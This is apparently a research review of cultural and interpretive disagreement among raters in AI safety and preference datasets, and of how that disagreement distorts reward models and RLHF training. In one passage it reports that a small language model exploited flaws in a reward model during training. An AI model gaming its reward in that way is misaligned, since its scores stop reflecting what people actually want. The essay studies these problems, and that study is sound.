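
In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 173 people in the United States and India to judge 990 English conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. These conversations make up DICES-990, the larger part of the dataset. Each received 60 to 70 ratings, whereas most projects collect three to five.

Raters in both countries judged conversations from the same set, so a difference between the countries is unlikely to come from the texts. Raters also marked on the form whether a conversation was comprehensible and what was wrong with it, such as misinformation or incitement to hatred. If one rater ticks misinformation and another ticks hatred, they have evidently noticed different things. But if one ticks hatred and the other ticks nothing, the form doesn't show whether the second rater missed an insult or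 didn't mind it.

The Brazilian and Chinese scores come from *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), in which 4,309 people in 21 countries each rated 40 English items, including five obviously harmless ones that served as a check. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. The researchers chose many comments that earlier raters had disagreed about or that mentioned religion, gender or sexual orientation, so raters probably disagreed more than they would about ordinary text.

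Average scores were lowest in Oceania and in the region covering China and its neighbours, at 0.80, and highest in the Arab countries, at 1.19. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variation in scores, country for 2.9 per cent and region for 0.7 per cent. Country and region together therefore accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation between people. Raters agreed only slightly more with people from their own region than with people from other regions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 across them.

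D3CODE also included a test of whether people were using different definitions. Half of the raters read that "extremely offensive" language meant profanity or strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language intended to insult a person or group. The other half used their own definition. The regional differences were somewhat smaller among raters who had the definition, but still clear. (The F statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation inside them, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it.)

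This suggests that different ideas of what "offensive" means explain only part of the gap. However, the definition covers only the top of the scale, so raters still have to decide what counts as rude. It also doesn't help them understand the comment. For example, one comment asks whether God's law changes because a growing majority of Americans support adultery, abortion, same-sex marriage and "even theft". Raters in North America and the Arab countries mostly found it offensive, while those in Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa mostly did not. Even raters who gave the same label may have objected to different things, some to the attack on same-sex marriage and others to the claim that Americans support theft.

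Davani and colleagues tested whether values contributed to the regional differences by giving everyone a questionnaire about six kinds of moral concern. Two of these, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), helped explain the differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive.

This is some of the best evidence that values affect the labels, but response style could produce the same pattern. Both the questionnaire and the offensiveness task used rating scales, so someone who tends to choose high numbers would score high on both. The raters who agreed most with the statements about all six moral concerns came mainly from India and its region, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries, and they may have had strong moral convictions, a habit of agreeing or both. But a habit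 of choosing high numbers should have linked all six concerns to the regional differences, and only two showed a significant link.

Raters could also answer "I do not understand this message". On average, raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so for about 6 per cent of items, compared with 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. This is surprising, since most of the native English speakers were in the first three regions. Fluent readers may have been more likely to notice that a comment lacked context, or more willing to admit that they did not understand it, so a low rate of this answer does not show that raters understood the items.

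### Comments that only one group finds unsafe

Even if country explains little of the overall variation in ratings, it can determine the label for some items. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by whether people hold more traditional or more secular values, and whether they emphasise survival (economic and physical security) or self-expression more. They called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe. In most of the datasets they could test, about 10 per cent of items were culturally sensitive. A developer without raters from the group that considered an item unsafe would have labelled it safe.

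The 10 per cent figure depends on small numbers of raters. A group needed only three votes to be counted. If two of the three were "unsafe", the researchers' formula gave a 69 per cent likelihood that most of that group would call the item unsafe, which was above the 50 per cent threshold. Two people could therefore cause an item to be classed as culturally sensitive if nearly everyone in the other groups called it safe. When the researchers raised the threshold to 70 per cent, which two votes out of three can't reach, only about 3 per cent of items qualified.

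Differences in how raters use scales may also have affected the result. For datasets with rating scales, the researchers generally counted any score above the lowest as "unsafe". Raters who avoid the lowest score would therefore appear to find more content unsafe than raters who use it freely.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Unlike the raters in DICES and D3CODE, who judged other people's words, PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, though the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. The participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models.

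Raters who write the prompt know what the user meant, so they can't make the mistake that Ruth or Daniel made. But people hardly ever rated the same text, so if Kenyans and Canadians score replies differently, it may be because they asked about different things. Several people did write some prompts in nearly the same words, such as "Does God exist?", and individuals still differed in which replies they preferred.

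The models' rankings varied with where participants came from. Compared with the overall ranking, a Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. The researchers ranked the models by which reply each person scored higher, because slider scores are harder to compare between people. Differences in how people use the scale therefore can't explain much of the change. Chance might explain much of it, since rankings based on random samples of 100 people were also unstable.

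A follow-up study gives another reason to doubt that preferences divide neatly by background. Kirk and colleagues tuned a model to each returning participant's own PRISM ratings and trained another on everyone's ratings. Participants, who didn't know which model was which, liked their personal model only slightly more than the shared one. That may partly be because the median participant had provided only 19 comparisons to train on.

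PRISM may also understate differences in values because the replies were too similar. Raters can't show that they prefer a religious reply to a secular one if every reply is secular. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* tested AI models' default replies to everyday prompts. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, a set of four replies included none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasised survival.

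For the Community Alignment dataset, researchers asked a model to write several replies that represented different values. Raters in five countries made 233,319 comparisons, 66 per cent of them in languages other than English. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons.

The same project surveyed representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the five countries, using 60 prompts professionally translated into the local languages. Country again explained little of the variation in preferences. In all five countries, the typical person preferred balanced replies, but a substantial number preferred each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values.

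Of these datasets, Community Alignment is the best suited to separating differences in raters' values from differences in how they read a prompt, because people in different countries judged the same prompts and often gave reasons. The researchers give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". A rater might prefer a reply about faith for religious reasons, or because they assume that someone has died. Another might prefer a practical reply because they think the user has lost a job. A short explanation could reveal the rater's reason, which can't be inferred from the label alone.

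Community Alignment can't easily separate country from language, since French raters mostly read French and Italian raters mostly read Italian. In the survey, Indian participants read Hindi or English, which allows a comparison of the two languages within one country. But Indians who read English may also differ from those who read Hindi in education and income.

### Different stories for each country

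*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) examined whether people in 12 countries agree about when an AI system is misbehaving, for example by encouraging a delusion or showing political bias. Its approach was almost the opposite of Community Alignment's. An AI model wrote a separate set of 31 short scenarios in English for each country, and five people from that country judged them.

One scenario for the Philippines concerned *usog*, a folk belief that a stranger's greeting or attention can make a child ill. The AI system rejected this explanation and named medical causes, but helped the user keep a record of the stranger's visit and the child's symptoms. Raters had to say whether the system was encouraging a delusion. Each answer came with a reason. One reason, for example, was that the record was meant for a doctor and did not count as evidence for the belief.

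Including a reason with each answer makes the answer's meaning clearer, but raters who agree with an answer and not with its reason have no option that fits their view. The bigger problem is that raters in Germany and Nigeria judged different stories from the Filipino raters. If they were stricter, they might have had higher standards or read about an AI system that behaved worse.

The scenarios addressed 11 general questions, such as whether practical help counts as endorsing the belief behind it. All 12 countries had the same majority answer on only one of these questions. This is limited evidence of cultural difference, because each country provided only about 14 answers per question. If 60 per cent of people in each of two countries would answer yes and the rest no, samples of 15 answers from each country would produce different majorities about a third of the time. Raters from the same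 country also disagreed a good deal, with agreement averaging only 0.28 and ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria.

The second part of the study tested 13 AI models, whose behaviour changed considerably when the conversations were set in particular countries. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.8 for political bias when the scenario mentioned no country and 2.7 when it mentioned one. But another AI model assigned these scores, so they are evidence about how models behave, not about how people in those countries would judge that behaviour.

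### Diversity or measurement failure

Aroyo and colleagues deliberately call differences between raters diversity instead of bias. They argue that developers shouldn't assume these differences need removing, because a system that works for one part of the population may fail another. Davani and colleagues similarly refuse to treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's. On this view, averaging everyone's answers imposes the majority's idea of safety on everyone else.

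*Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* warns that people can mistake response styles for real differences between groups. Preserving these false differences in an AI system would not respect anyone's values and could harm the group it was meant to help. For example, a developer might conclude from low scores on a scale that people in one country don't mind abuse.

Disagreement is most worth preserving when the text is hard to misread. One comment that Saakyan and colleagues classed as culturally sensitive praises Uganda for "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Among countries with secular values, 11 of 15 raters in those that emphasise self-expression considered it harmful, compared with 1 of 5 in those that emphasise survival. The writer's attitude is clear, so the raters probably disagreed about whether expressing it does harm.

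Another commenter begins with "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will need to "wise up". None of 8 raters from secular, self-expressive countries found the comment offensive, but all 5 from traditional, self-expressive ones did. Saakyan and colleagues attribute this split to differing reverence for religious institutions. They may be right, but the commenter doesn't say what is disgusting. Raters who pictured an abuse scandal would have read the comment as a complaint about a crime, while those with nothing particular in mind would have read it as an insult to Catholics.

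## How mixed readings distort the reward model

Some raters who labelled a comment about the Catholic Church pictured an abuse scandal, while others pictured nothing in particular. A reward model trained on their labels is given the comment but not what each rater pictured. How much this distorts its scores depends on how many raters adopted each reading.

### One score for two readings

Take the story of the sister and her boss, where Response A praises a confession and Response B gives advice on correcting a superior. Suppose a share *q* of raters think the sister made the mistake (reading 1) and the rest think the boss did (reading 2). If raters with reading 1 choose A with probability p1, and those with reading 2 choose it with probability p2, the share of labels for A is

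P = q × p1 + (1 − q) × p2

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap d = r_A − r_B predicts a share of 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The best-fitting gap for a single pair makes the predicted share equal the actual one, so

d = ln(P / (1 − P))

This is the log-odds of the share. Let p1 be 0.9 and p2 be 0.2. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that most people who picture a confession would choose A and most who picture a criticism would choose B.

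| Raters who think the sister made the mistake (%) | Share choosing A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | +2.20 |
| 60 | 0.62 | +0.49 |
| 35 | 0.445 | −0.22 |
| 0 | 0.20 | −1.39 |

If a developer moves from a workforce in which 60 per cent picture a confession to one in which 35 per cent do, the reward model switches to scoring B above A. This happens even if raters in both workforces have the same values and would make the same choices if they read the prompt the same way. The order changes when *q* falls below about 43 per cent. Neither workforce produces the gap the developer needs, which is +2.20 if the user meant that the sister was at fault and −1.39 if the user meant the boss.

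A gap of half a point may seem harmless, but training can magnify it. If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, the best solution follows a formula that Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out:

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

If β = 0.1 and the model gave the two responses equally often before training, a gap of +0.49 makes it give A more than 99 per cent of the time, and a gap of −0.22 makes it give A about 10 per cent of the time. Real training stops short of this ideal solution. The reward model also shares its parameters across thousands of prompts, so the gap it learns for a pair won't exactly match that pair's log-odds. The calculation is therefore a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

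### Majority votes and larger samples

Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. If each of five independent raters has a 62 per cent chance of choosing A, the probability that at least three do is

10 × 0.62³ × 0.38² + 5 × 0.62⁴ × 0.38 + 0.62⁵ ≈ 0.72

A reward model trained on such votes, over many prompts with the same ambiguity, would learn a gap of about 0.93 instead of 0.49, although the raters agree no more than before. With 101 raters per pair, A would win about 99 per cent of the votes. Majority voting works well when most raters know the right answer and the others make random mistakes, but here it treats 38 per cent of the labels as mistakes.

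Keeping every label avoids this exaggeration but doesn't remove the underlying bias. With 100 labels, chance could easily move the share nearly ten points either side of 62 per cent, and with 10,000 labels only about one point. But if all the raters had pictured a confession, the share would have been 90 per cent. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce that 28-point error, because the mixture of readings stays the same.

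*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a vote can discard. Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A developer who keeps only the winning answer must drop one of these dates. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI replies to 107 prompts on locally contested subjects. Each prompt had three replies, which three people marked as acceptable or not. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two replies each had majority support.

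That figure doesn't show that the prompts had several readings. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all replies, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80 per cent of the prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended a discarded reply from a coherent local or practical point of view.

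In the same study, reply A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although they had majority support on similar numbers of prompts (79, 80 and 73). Ties are common with three raters. If ties went to the earlier letter, random ratings would produce roughly 56, 31 and 19 wins, so A's lead may be largely due to the tie-breaking rule. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, but one trained on those winners would have learned to favour A.

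### Different causes, identical labels

A developer who finds that 62 per cent of labels favour A can't tell from that figure how the raters read the scenario. The figure would be the same if every rater thought the sister had made the mistake and 38 per cent objected to praising her for admitting it.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this point. They distinguish the average preference for one response, lasting disagreement between people, and the share of answers that would have been a tie or a refusal if the form had allowed it. Anonymous choices between two options reveal only the average preference. An even split could come from people who all choose at random, from two groups with fixed, opposite preferences, or from people who have no preference but must choose. Collecting more labels of the same kind would still not distinguish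 these cases.

If the same people label a pair twice, researchers can detect lasting disagreement by checking whether two raters disagree more often than one rater contradicts an earlier answer. In the sister example with *q* = 0.60, two different raters would disagree 47 per cent of the time, while a rater who kept the same reading would contradict an earlier label 24 per cent of the time. Researchers can identify the non-answers by letting raters abstain.

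These additions still don't separate readings from values. Suppose everyone agreed that the sister had made the mistake, but 60 per cent of raters admired candour and chose A nine times in ten, while 40 per cent preferred discretion and chose A twice in ten. The repeated labels would follow the same pattern as before.

Rankings have the same limitation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports a proof that identifying different types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) also argues for going beyond two-way comparisons. But a developer who found two types of rater in the rankings would still not know whether they wanted different things or had understood the prompt differently.

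### Hidden context and the Borda count

With more than two responses, the errors become harder to predict. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyse "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which objective they were labelling for. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention raters who interpret the instructions differently, and a rater's reading of an ambiguous prompt also fits the definition.

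They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count, provided that developers compare randomly chosen pairs and have unlimited data. For *n* possible responses, the count for response *a* is

Borda(a) = (1/n) × the sum, over every response b, of P(a preferred to b)

A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives, counting a comparison with itself as one half. It does not measure how much they prefer it.

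Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. To add some numbers, suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit when a reply covers the grants, and the other 20 per cent gain 20 points. The average benefit of covering them is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points. But the reply that covers them has a Borda count of 0.35, against 0.65 for the reply that doesn't, so training would discourage the chatbot from mentioning the grants.

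The same reversal can happen when raters read a scenario differently. If 40 per cent of raters picture a confession, 48 per cent of labels favour A, so B gets the higher score. But if the gap under each reading measures how much better one response is, the average gap is 0.4 × 2.20 + 0.6 × (−1.39), or about +0.05, which slightly favours A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings agree if hidden context adds the same sort of random noise to every response. That describes clicking errors reasonably well, but not readings, because picturing the boss's mistake makes B more suitable and A less so. In general, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a label records which response someone preferred but not how strongly.

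Shirali and colleagues mainly study direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the labels without a separate reward model, but they explain that their results extend to RLHF. In one of their examples, three equally large groups rate summaries. One group gives 4 points to long summaries, 1 to medium and 0 to short, another gives 4 to short, 1 to medium and 0 to long, and the last gives 1 to medium and 0 to the others. Medium summaries average only 1 point, compared with 1.33 for long and short ones, but they win 50.3 per cent of comparisons with either alternative, so they get the top score.

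With an ambiguous prompt, a vague reply that suits neither reading well could similarly score highest. Some compromises are sensible, such as a reply that covers both versions of the sister's story when nobody knows which one the user meant.

A harder problem to defend is that scores can depend on which responses the developer happened to sample. In another case from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups value three responses as follows:

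| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Y gets the top score if Z makes up 2 per cent of the sampled responses, but X does if Z makes up 4 per cent. The ranking changes because no single set of scores fits a mixture of two groups. Y beats X in 50.2 per cent of comparisons and Z in 52.0 per cent, so the Bradley–Terry model would predict that X beats Z about 52 per cent of the time, but X actually does so 57 per cent of the time. The fitted scores can't match all three rates, and pairs that appear more often have more influence on them. The same thing happens with a mixture of two readings.

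Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a real dataset, HH-RLHF, which pools answers to two questions. Half of its comparisons record which reply was more helpful, and the other half record which was more harmless. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on the full dataset, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

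| Labels used for training | Harmful reply scored above the safe one (%) | Agreement with raters on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |

The pooled model favoured the harmful reply in a quarter of cases, although raters were not asked to do this under either question. Developers can separate the two halves of this dataset because they know which question each rater was answering. If raters had instead been given a vague word like "better" and had interpreted it in these two ways, the pooled labels could have looked the same, but developers would have had no record of which interpretation each rater used.

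### Reward models on disputed pairs

The log-odds formula suggests that a reward model should give a smaller gap when raters are divided, so a small gap could be a warning sign. *Diverging Preferences* tested this with reward models trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using 500 new examples from each dataset. The gaps on disputed pairs were similar to those on pairs where raters agreed. For example, one model trained on combined helpfulness scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they strongly disagreed. When most raters had called a tie, it predicted 0.86.

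Training on every label instead of the majority's choice made the Bradley–Terry models' predictions less extreme. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the average predicted probability for the higher-scoring reply fell from 79 to 67 per cent. But the models became no better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones. Perhaps, with only a few labels per pair, they mostly learned general features such as length and applied them to every pair.

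The researchers then built distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each reply. One version predicts an average and a variance, and another predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5. They measured how well a model detects disputes using AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random agreed one (0.5 for guessing).

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy (%) | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy (%) | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
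|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3 | 0.458 | 68.3 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8 | 0.438 | 67.8 | 0.489 |
| Average and variance | 66.4 | 0.615 | 68.4 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | – | – | 65.9 | 0.648 |

The best distributional model's AUROC was 0.16 higher than the best Bradley–Terry model's on each dataset. It was no less accurate on MultiPref, but about two percentage points less accurate on HelpSteer2. The improvement is modest, since even a model with an AUROC of 0.648 ranks the wrong pair as more disputed about a third of the time. Detecting a dispute also doesn't identify its cause. Underspecified prompts contributed to only about a fifth of the disagreements in these datasets, so a model could do well on this test by recognising disputes over length and format.

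An average and a variance also describe scores with a single peak, but two readings should produce two peaks. Raters who picture the sister's confession would score Response A high, those who picture the boss's error would score it low, and few would be in between. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that human scores often form clusters or opposing groups. Its reward model can predict several peaks, and did so more often for replies on which people disagreed more. But opposing values could also produce two peaks, even if raters read the scenario the same way.

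Many developers use an AI model as a judge instead of a reward model, but the judge in *Diverging Preferences* was no better at recognising disputes. It picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed on and 73.1 per cent of those they agreed on. For underspecified prompts, a judge gave replies that covered several readings an average of 8.48 out of 10, and replies that asked the user what they meant an average of 6.94. Training a chatbot on such scores would make it less likely to ask, even when asking is the best way to resolve the ambiguity.

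### Richer models of disagreement

A defender of RLHF could accept all this but blame the Bradley–Terry model's simple account of disagreement, and argue that a reward model with a richer account of noise would solve the problem. Some evidence supports this. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained distributional models on the pooled HH-RLHF data and scored each reply by the low end of its predicted range. One version scored the harmful reply higher on 13.4 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1 per cent for the ordinary pooled model, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two points lower. The method penalises replies that raters would disagree about, so it can help even when nobody knows why they disagree.

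However, a model with more freedom is also harder to pin down. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, examine reward models that predict an average score *r* and a spread *s* for each reply. The predicted share of labels for A is

P = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged. A share of 62 per cent could mean a gap of 0.31 with a combined spread of 1, or a gap of 3.1 with a combined spread of 10. Comparisons alone can't determine which is right.

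Fang and colleagues address this by adding two labels for each reply, one recording whether it meets a low standard of quality and the other whether it meets a high one. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, one version trained on MultiPref scored 80.4 per cent, against 71.7 per cent for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. On PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, the Bradley–Terry model scored slightly higher, at 59.3 per cent against 58.2 per cent.

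They also used the reward models to train a small language model. Its performance soon deteriorated with the majority-vote model or the version without the extra labels, as it exploited flaws in the reward model, but held up with the version that had the extra labels. However, another reward model scored the replies in this test, so the result doesn't show that people would have preferred them.

The extra labels came from AI judges or an existing reward model. They fix the scale, but they also reflect those models' reading of the scenario. Human labels would have the same weakness, since a person who thinks the boss made the mistake will say that Response A fails even the low standard.

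Richer noise models can reduce the harm from treating a dispute as settled, but developers still need to know what raters disagreed about. The predicted distribution could be identical whether raters are divided over who made the mistake or over whether to confess to a boss. In the first case, the chatbot should ask who made the mistake or cover both possibilities. In the second, the raters all understand the story, so asking that question would achieve nothing.

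*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) proposes a different remedy in its title. It argues that a reward model trained on pooled labels can't distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. That claim is too strong for a model trained on every label, which should score two replies far apart when raters are unanimous and the same when they split evenly. But such a model can't distinguish an even split from general agreement that the replies are equally good. A personal reward model for Daniel would avoid that confusion, though it would learn how he reads pronouns along with what he values. Learning his reading of pronouns might help with prompts he writes but mislead the model when he judges someone else's.

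### Cultural prompts and trained models

Reward models have shown clear weaknesses in tests on cultural prompts, though raters' readings may not have caused them. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 items from ten cultures. Each item has one culturally appropriate reply and three inappropriate ones, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The best model averaged 76.5 per cent, ranging from 69.9 in Arabic to 83.4 in German. Reward models did best on safety and worst on questions about values.

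The low scores on values are hard to interpret. AI models wrote the appropriate replies from reference material about the culture in question, and the inappropriate ones from material that didn't match it. This method treats each culture as having one right answer, even though people in the same country often disagree. A reward model that picks the "wrong" reply may be reflecting a real minority view.

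Zhang and colleagues found clearer evidence of error in a follow-up test. In replies about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture, they changed either the central cultural fact or only surface features, such as the phrasing, the language or an explicit mention of the culture. The best reward models' scores depended mainly on the facts, but those of weaker models depended more on the surface features. A weaker model could therefore score a reply higher because it names the right country, even if its claims about that country are false.

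Different training data can help. *CRISP* (2026) trained reward models on preferences about culturally appropriate behaviour and used them to choose the best of several replies. These models outperformed much larger general reward models, so size alone does not make up for a lack of relevant labels.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' scores with the opinions of different social groups and found that the models tended to favour the same groups. On the OpinionQA question set, the rank correlation between models' orderings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, looked inside language models as they processed replies that PRISM participants had chosen or rejected, with the conversations grouped by location and age. They found a difference between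 chosen and rejected replies in models that had only had their initial training, but it was much smaller or absent in versions trained further to follow instructions and preferences. They conclude that the models with further training make poor judges for people whose preferences differ from the ones used in training. Neither study can show whether the groups had different values or had read the material differently.

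Weaknesses in a reward model carry over to the language model trained with it. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in how well the copies did on cultural tasks, whereas scores on a translated general benchmark explained less than 10 per cent. AI judges graded some of these tasks, so part of the link may come from AI models agreeing with one another.

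None of these experiments measured how much mixed readings have changed a deployed chatbot. They used public datasets and mostly small open models, and companies rarely publish the labels behind their products. The experiments also didn't change how raters read a prompt while keeping the raters' values the same. The closest to such a test is the small delivery-game experiment, in which the wording of the question seemed to affect how well the trained system drove.

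## How to detect and repair an ambiguous question

A label doesn't record how the rater read the question, so the people who collect labels have to check the question for ambiguity themselves. This takes the least work before rating begins.

### Before collection

Survey researchers mostly rely on cognitive interviews. *The devil is in the detail*, a paper on health surveys, describes how an interviewer asks the question exactly as written, records the answer using the original options, and then finds out how the participant understood it. Participants may think aloud as they answer, which gives the interviewer little chance to influence them but confuses many people, especially those with less education. Alternatively, the interviewer can ask specific questions. "Who made the mistake?" would immediately distinguish Ruth's interpretation from Daniel's, but an interviewer would ask it only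 after noticing that "she" was ambiguous.

Asking people to restate the question can reveal unexpected readings. *Use of Cognitive Interviews to Adapt PROMIS Measurement Items for Spanish Speakers* lists paraphrasing among the standard techniques. Ruth might restate a question as, "The sister owned up to something. Was that wise?" If a participant only repeats the phrase "she had made a mistake", the interviewer still has to follow up to learn how they understood it. Restating takes a minute or so, and a developer could add it to an online trial with a few dozen raters.

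Interviews are worth the trouble because people often answer questions they haven't understood, as *Women view key sexual behaviours as the trigger for the onset* points out. But they are slow, so many projects hold only a few. For *Development and validation of behavioral intention measures of an E-vapor product*, three interviewers spent three days on interviews of about an hour each, and every participant received $125. The first pretest in *Optimizing patient-reported sociodemographic measures in health care* consisted of six interviews with relatives, acquaintances and neighbours. If 20 per cent of people read a question in an unexpected way, six interviews with randomly chosen people have a 26 per cent chance of missing that reading (0.8⁶), and fifteen have about a 4 per cent chance.

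*EmpathiSEr* (2025) notes that interviews also reveal less when people answer without reflection. Readers usually interpret a pronoun automatically, so they can say whom they pictured but probably not why.

If raters will work in several languages, two teams can translate the question independently and compare the results. One French team might make the boss a man (*patron*), so that *elle* can only mean the sister. The other might choose *patronne*, which keeps the ambiguity. The difference would alert the developer to a problem in the English. Back-translation, or translating the text back into the original language, would miss this problem because both French versions become "she had made a mistake" again. *Bridging language barriers in developing valid health policy research tools* recommends cognitive interviews in addition to back-translation. Two teams cost about twice as much as one,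 and they will miss any ambiguity that both languages share.

AI review of survey questions costs almost nothing. Metheney and Yehle (2025), in *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, tested it on 262 questions from three established surveys. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to list up to five features of each question that could lead people to interpret it differently. Each model reviewed the questions as a survey expert, as a linguist and with no assigned role, so every question went through six versions of the review. Metheney and Yehle then sorted the comments into eleven types of problem, such as vague terms and leading questions.

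Metheney applied the same list to the questions by hand. She and the AI models agreed about 80 per cent of the time on whether a question had a given problem. Only she found the problem in about 5 per cent of cases, and only the AI did in about 15 per cent. GPT-4 flagged more problems than GPT-3.5, and the models flagged more when told to act as a survey expert.

The models rarely missed what the human found, but they flagged many doubtful problems. They commented on vague wording in 98 per cent of the reviews, so these comments don't help a developer decide which questions to rewrite. More importantly here, the models confused differences in opinion with differences in interpretation. Among the comments that fitted none of the eleven types, 41 per cent explained why people might *answer* differently, for instance because they work in technology, when the task was to explain why they might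 *interpret* the question differently. Both models are now several generations old, so current ones may do better. The prompt also specified respondents from a single culture, so the experiment can't show whether AI review finds wording that two cultures interpret differently.

Interviewing simulated people is a poor substitute for interviewing real ones. A simulated Japanese rater's answers, for example, would mostly reflect what the model assumes about Japan. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared a model's simulated answers with real ones from 30 countries. Within countries, the median correlation was 0.01 when the answer scale had only numbers and 0.08 when its ends also had verbal labels.

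### During collection

A developer who suspects a problem with a question's wording can randomly assign raters to alternative wordings. If the labels differ by more than chance would explain, the wording matters. The test doesn't show which wording raters understood correctly, and it takes many raters. It needs about 390 raters per wording to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

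In a reading check, the rater chooses a reply and then answers a direct question about the scenario, such as "Who made the mistake?", with the options "the sister", "the boss" and "I can't tell". This takes a few seconds, but it only covers ambiguities the developer has thought of. An open question can catch others. For *CEI* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand implied meaning, annotators wrote two to four sentences about each scenario, including any alternative interpretations they had considered. They finished 60 scenarios in about an hour, but they were working for a course grade, and paid raters may write less.

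The order of the questions matters too. A rater who sees the check first may notice an ambiguity they would have missed, while one who sees it after answering may come up with a reading that justifies their answer. Putting the check first for half the raters and second for the other half would show whether it changes the labels.

Repeated items detect slips, non-attitudes and raters who switch between readings. Repeating 5 per cent of items adds about 5 per cent to the cost. Each repeat should come well after the original item. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) found that people who rated the same words twice were less consistent when more time had passed between ratings, so a repeat after five minutes may partly test memory. Repeats can't detect someone like Daniel, who reads the prompt the same way every time.

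A "cannot tell" option lets raters report an ambiguity they notice. It should be separate from a tie, because "these replies are equally good" and "I don't know what the user means" need different remedies. The annotators in *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) could similarly flag a question as "too difficult" or "not clear or ambiguous". Some raters may use such an option to skip hard work. Ruth and Daniel would never use it, because each thinks the prompt is clear.

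Anchoring vignettes deal with differences in how raters use a scale. Every rater scores the same fixed examples along with the item of interest, and the researcher expresses the item's score relative to theirs. Suppose three people rate politeness from 1 to 7 for a curt example, a courteous example and a chatbot's reply. The correction is

corrected score = (reply − curt example) / (courteous example − curt example)

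| Rater | Curt example | Courteous example | Chatbot's reply | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.75 |

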